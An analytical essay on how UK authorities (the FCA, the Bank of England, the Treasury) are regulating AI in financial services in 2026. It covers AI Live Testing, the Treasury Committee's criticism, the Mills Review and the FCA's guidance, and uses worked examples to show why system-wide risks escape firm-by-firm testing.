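Suppose a bank tests an AI system that decides customers' complaints. The system is right in 96 per cent of cases for most customers, but in only 80 per cent for the 10 per cent of customers who write in poor English. The overall figure of 94.4 per cent hides this problem. A random sample of 200 complaints would include only about 20 from the smaller group, so the testers should sample that group separately. With a few hundred cases in that separate sample, they would have a very good chance of finding the gap.

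The test would not settle what standard the bank has to meet. Respondents asked the FCA whether 90 per cent accuracy was enough or 95 was needed, and whether AI had to outperform human staff or only match them. The answers should depend on the use, because an error in handling a complaint is easier to correct than an error in pension advice.

The FCA says AI Live Testing gives participants tailored support, and its descriptions of the scheme do not offer to waive any rule. The scheme is therefore closest to Armstrong's advisory mode, as was the FCA's original sandbox. Some respondents had hoped for "regulatory comfort", for example through individual guidance. A few wanted a safe harbour for firms that share their results, including their failures. The FCA said it would consider these suggestions.

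Keeping the rules in place protects the customers in the test, but firms have less reason to be candid than in the EU's AI sandboxes, which offer protection from fines. This may be why respondents wanted the FCA to keep testing separate from supervision. A reasonable compromise would be not to fine a firm for a problem if it reports the problem promptly, corrects it and compensates customers.

The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. By then, firms in the second cohort will have been testing for at most a year, which is long enough to judge a complaints system but too short to judge advice on debt or investments, where the results of a mistake may take years to appear. With perhaps 10 to 20 firms in all, percentages will mean little. An account of the failures would be more useful than the success stories that respondents repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise.

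### Who supplies the tests and the models

Advai was among the respondents to the FCA's proposal for AI Live Testing. That was not improper, and a regulator with too few engineers has good reason to bring in specialists. But if the scheme's methods become the industry standard, Advai will be well placed to sell them. The FCA could reduce this advantage by publishing the methods in enough detail for competitors to use.

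A similar question arises if an AI developer supplies models to a regulator's scheme. The FCA launched the Supercharged Sandbox with help from the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Access to a leading developer's models would help start-ups that could not otherwise afford them and let the FCA's staff learn how the models behave.

The developer would benefit too. Start-ups would design their products around its models, and switching later could be expensive. The developer's staff would also get to know officials who might later have to decide whether the financial sector relies on the company too much. The scheme could then increase that reliance, which is one of the AI risks it is meant to reveal. The FCA could offer models from several developers, ask firms to show that their products work with at least two, and publish the terms on which it gets access. It should also keep suppliers out of any decision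 about whether a test succeeded.

### The Treasury Committee's charge

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services. The committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened.

The committee noted that about three-quarters of financial firms in the UK already used AI. Its concerns about consumers included lending and insurance decisions that nobody could explain, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, misleading advice from chatbots, and fraud. It also worried that firms depended on a few American technology companies, and that AI systems might all react to a shock in the same way.

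One piece of evidence was the Treasury's record under the critical third parties regime, which lets it designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. The financial regulators can then oversee those suppliers' services directly. More than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had designated no suppliers, even though an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 had disrupted several British banks.

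The committee made three main demands:

- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests designed for AI, to see how firms and markets would cope with a shock that it caused or made worse.
- By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers need to know about the systems they answer for.
- By the end of 2026, the Treasury should designate the AI and cloud companies that the financial sector cannot do without.

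The FCA welcomed the committee's interest and promised further guidance, but still held that AI did not need its own rules. The Bank replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and make the system more resilient. The Treasury said it wanted to balance those risks against AI's potential. In early 2026 the government appointed two "AI champions" from Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, whose terms ran to 30 September, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. They were to advise the Treasury on high-impact uses of AI and engage with regulators. They know the industry well, but they work for firms that gain from wider use of AI, so their advice could not replace a stress test.

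The "wait and see" criticism was only partly fair. The FCA had already started AI Live Testing, and the FCA and the Bank of England had surveyed firms' use of AI several times. But the authorities had not said what evidence would lead them to write a new rule. For example, the FCA could have said that it would act if more than a fifth of large lenders used the same model to make credit decisions.

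Much of the committee's evidence was about what might go wrong, and the authorities could reasonably call this too weak a basis for detailed rules. It supported stress tests much better, since they are meant to find out how bad a possible harm could be before it happens.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) came out on 6 July and drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

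Mills describes five levels of increasing AI independence, each named after the role left to the human. He then assesses how well existing rules would work at each level. The rules he assesses include those on operational resilience, which require firms to limit how long an important service can be out of action.

| Human's role | What the AI might do | Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty | Operational resilience rules |
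|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Explain the features of an account | Effective | Harder to apply |
| 2. Collaborator | Compare savings accounts with the customer | Effective | Harder to apply |
| 3. Consultant | Draw up a plan for switching accounts and ask for preferences | Effective | Harder to apply |
| 4. Approver | Prepare a transfer for the customer to approve | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
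| 5. Observer | Make transfers within agreed limits and keep a record | Under pressure | Possible failure of the whole system |

Mills concludes that the framework is sound and does not need replacing. None of the firms that responded wanted to change the principle that senior managers are accountable. But he finds that risk is moving from individual firms to the system, because many firms rely on the same models, data and computers.

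The resilience rules come under strain even at the first level, because a bank that keeps a person in charge of every decision may still have to stop work when its supplier's model fails. Limits on what AI may do without human approval would therefore leave much of the system-wide risk in place.

Mills also points out that if enough people let AI agents manage their money, the agents could move savings between banks continuously. In a test with 5,000 customers who have £10,000 each, the invented savings agent described earlier could move at most £50 million. Customers would earn more interest, and a large bank would hardly notice the loss of deposits. With a million such customers, similar agents could move £10 billion, perhaps within hours of one bank cutting its rate. The test would have correctly shown that the agent was good for each customer, but it would not have revealed the danger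 to banks.

The review makes seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review the boundary between regulated and unregulated activities, known as the perimeter.
2. Coordinate better with other authorities on risks that cross firms, sectors and borders.
3. Monitor the move towards more independent AI and adapt the rules.
4. Expand the AI Lab so that it can assess models and systems.
5. Lay the foundations for AI agents that act for customers, including ways to establish an agent's identity and authority.
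6. Use AI to supervise firms and to detect patterns across them.
7. Help to develop a free, trustworthy AI service for financial information and guidance.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's remit, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Many consumers do not know this. When the review's survey presented a scenario about investment advice from a general-purpose tool, only 40 per cent of respondents correctly said that there was no formal route to redress. Regulated firms complain that they cannot offer the kind of personal help that chatbots already give.

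Mills wants the FCA to finish a study of these tools within six months, by early January 2027, and then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory boundary, or leave it where it is. There are good arguments for caution about extending regulation, since only about 9 per cent of consumers use traditional financial advice, and for most people the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all. If regulation led developers to block every question about pensions, many people could be worse off. But the study is overdue, because the Consumer Duty does little good if customers increasingly get advice from companies it does not cover.

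Mills wants the FCA to track how far firms and customers move along the spectrum towards more independent AI, explain what "reasonable steps" means at each level, and make firms show that their controls work after launch as well as before. He writes that some rules will have to change once systems move beyond level 4. This is a start on the commitment that was missing in January, but to make it usable, the FCA would have to say which rules would change and how many systems would have to get that far first.

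Mills thinks the FCA may need to judge models for itself instead of relying on what firms and developers tell it. His proposed AI Lab would study new kinds of models before firms build them into important services, and publish what it learned. He does not want it to certify models. But the FCA would need developers' cooperation to see new models early, which could make it reluctant to criticise them.

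Mills also suggests asking the government to extend the critical third parties regime, which now covers only suppliers that matter to the stability of the financial system. A supplier could harm millions of customers without threatening that stability, for example if a faulty update caused dozens of lenders to misjudge applicants' incomes.

### What the FCA published in October and November

On 19 October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA was taking up six of the seven recommendations in its current work. Rusu also asked the developers of general-purpose chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information. The FCA can do little more than ask while these tools remain outside its remit.

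The same day, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) set out examples of good and poor practice. The FCA had collected them from its supervision, its meetings with industry and both testing schemes, so lessons from a few participants are now available to every firm. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins, divides them into three areas:

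| Area | What the examples cover |
|---|---|
| The Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers | Checking results for different groups of customers |
| Governance and accountability | Making it clear who is responsible for a system |
| Operational resilience | Preparing for a system or supplier to fail |

The examples add no new requirements, but the FCA says that firms remain responsible for AI they buy from suppliers. In April, after discussions with about 140 firms, the FCA had described assessing suppliers' use of AI as a "challenge" for firms, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

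The FCA published the guidance before the committee's deadline, but critics doubt that it is practical enough. Rundle (2026) argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that it sheds little light on what the FCA expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers warn of a crackdown on failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. If both are right, firms could face penalties for missing a standard they do not understand. The FCA could prevent this by publishing anonymous cases that explain which steps it considered reasonable or inadequate, and why.

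The FCA added to this guidance in November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents. A separate FCA online resource (2026) collects examples of how financial firms use AI. It should help firms that are behind their competitors, but it is a poor guide to risk unless it also includes projects that firms abandoned.

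Rusu's most promising proposal is that firms' major incident reports should cover significant AI failures, including near misses. Disasters are rare, so a regulator that studies only disasters will learn slowly. If ten banks report that a supplier's update nearly caused wrong payments, the FCA can warn other banks before one of them loses money.

### What tests of single firms miss

The latest survey by the Bank and the FCA makes system-wide harm look like a more immediate problem than independent AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in the series. In Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, the headline figure is that 86 per cent of firms use AI. More detailed results appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in the Financial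 Times:

| Survey finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI agents | 80% |
| Firms that give agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
| Most important AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 53% |
| Reported cloud and computing relationships held by three suppliers | 79% |
| Firms that say they understand suppliers' systems in depth | 24% |
| Firms that rely mainly on suppliers' own assurances about safety | 81% |

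Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported on themselves, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 2 per cent and 79 per cent is large. Firms have been careful about what they let AI do alone, but they already depend on the same few suppliers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the trade body techUK's view that sovereignty depends on control and choice. By that standard, the important question is how quickly a bank could switch suppliers. The FCA could measure this by asking banks to try it.

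Testing firm by firm cannot reveal most system-wide harms. Mills similarly writes that none of the build-up of such risks is "visible firm by firm". There are three reasons for this, and each calls for a different remedy.

Banks may share a supplier, but no single bank can see how many others use its own. The authorities can find out by asking every firm. The survey is a good start, but a full register of which models support which important services would be better.

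**A harm may be too small for one firm to notice.** Suppose 50 lenders use the same model to read applicants' payslips. Each lender checks 1,000 cases a month and normally finds errors in 2 per cent of them. An update raises the error rate to 2.5 per cent. The number of errors in a sample varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of cases and p is the normal error rate.

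| | One lender | All 50 lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Errors expected before the update | 20 | 1,000 |
| Errors expected after it | 25 | 1,250 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 31 |
| Increase in standard deviations | 1.1 | 8 |

Each lender would probably dismiss five extra errors as bad luck, but a regulator that combined the lenders' figures could be almost certain that something had changed. This is the best argument for Mills's proposal that the FCA use AI to watch for patterns across firms in near real time. The proposal would require firms to define errors the same way and report them promptly, which would be a burden, particularly for small firms. The FCA should also avoid relying on the same suppliers as the banks, because a single outage could disable both the banks' systems and the FCA's monitoring of them.

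**The harm may come from firms reacting to one another.** According to 凤凰网, a Wharton study simulated trading programs that did not communicate but could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another's trades. Combined records from normal times may not reveal a danger that appears only under stress, so the authorities would need a simulation.

Suppose ten funds use similar AI models, and each sells £80 million of shares for every 1 per cent that prices fall. Every £1 billion of sales pushes prices down by another 1 per cent. Bad news then causes an initial fall of 5 per cent. If only one fund uses such a model, each 1 per cent fall leads to a further fall of 0.08 per cent, and so on. The total fall is:

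5 ÷ (1 − 0.08) ≈ 5.4 per cent

If all ten funds use one, each 1 per cent fall leads to a further 0.8 per cent, and the total is:

5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25 per cent

Testing the funds one at a time would show that each adds about 0.4 percentage points to the fall. Ten such results would add up to about 4 points, but the true combined effect is 20. More tests of single funds would not correct this error, because they also leave out how the funds affect one another.

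The stress tests the committee asked for could include these reactions. The authorities would give every firm the same scenario, such as a sudden fall in share prices or the loss of a major AI supplier for two days. Each firm would run its systems and report what they would buy, sell or stop doing. The authorities would then estimate the effect on prices, send the new prices back to the firms and repeat the process. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank ran a similar joint exercise with about 50 firms, though it was not about AI. In July 2026 Mills still listed stress tests of how systems behave together as part of what supervision would need.

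AI would make such an exercise harder. Respondents to the FCA's proposal pointed out that a model can give different answers to the same question, so firms would have to run each scenario many times. They also noted that testing each model separately is not enough even within one firm, because firms increasingly link several AI systems together. The results would go out of date as firms changed their models, and foreign funds that trade in London might not take part.

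AI Live Testing could still help develop the method. The FCA already has a group of firms with working systems and technical staff who know them. It could give all of them the same scenario in the same week and compare their reactions, starting with the firms whose systems advise customers on investments. The group is too small to show how a real crash would unfold, but if most of the systems advised customers to sell, the FCA would have good reason to extend the exercise to the whole market.
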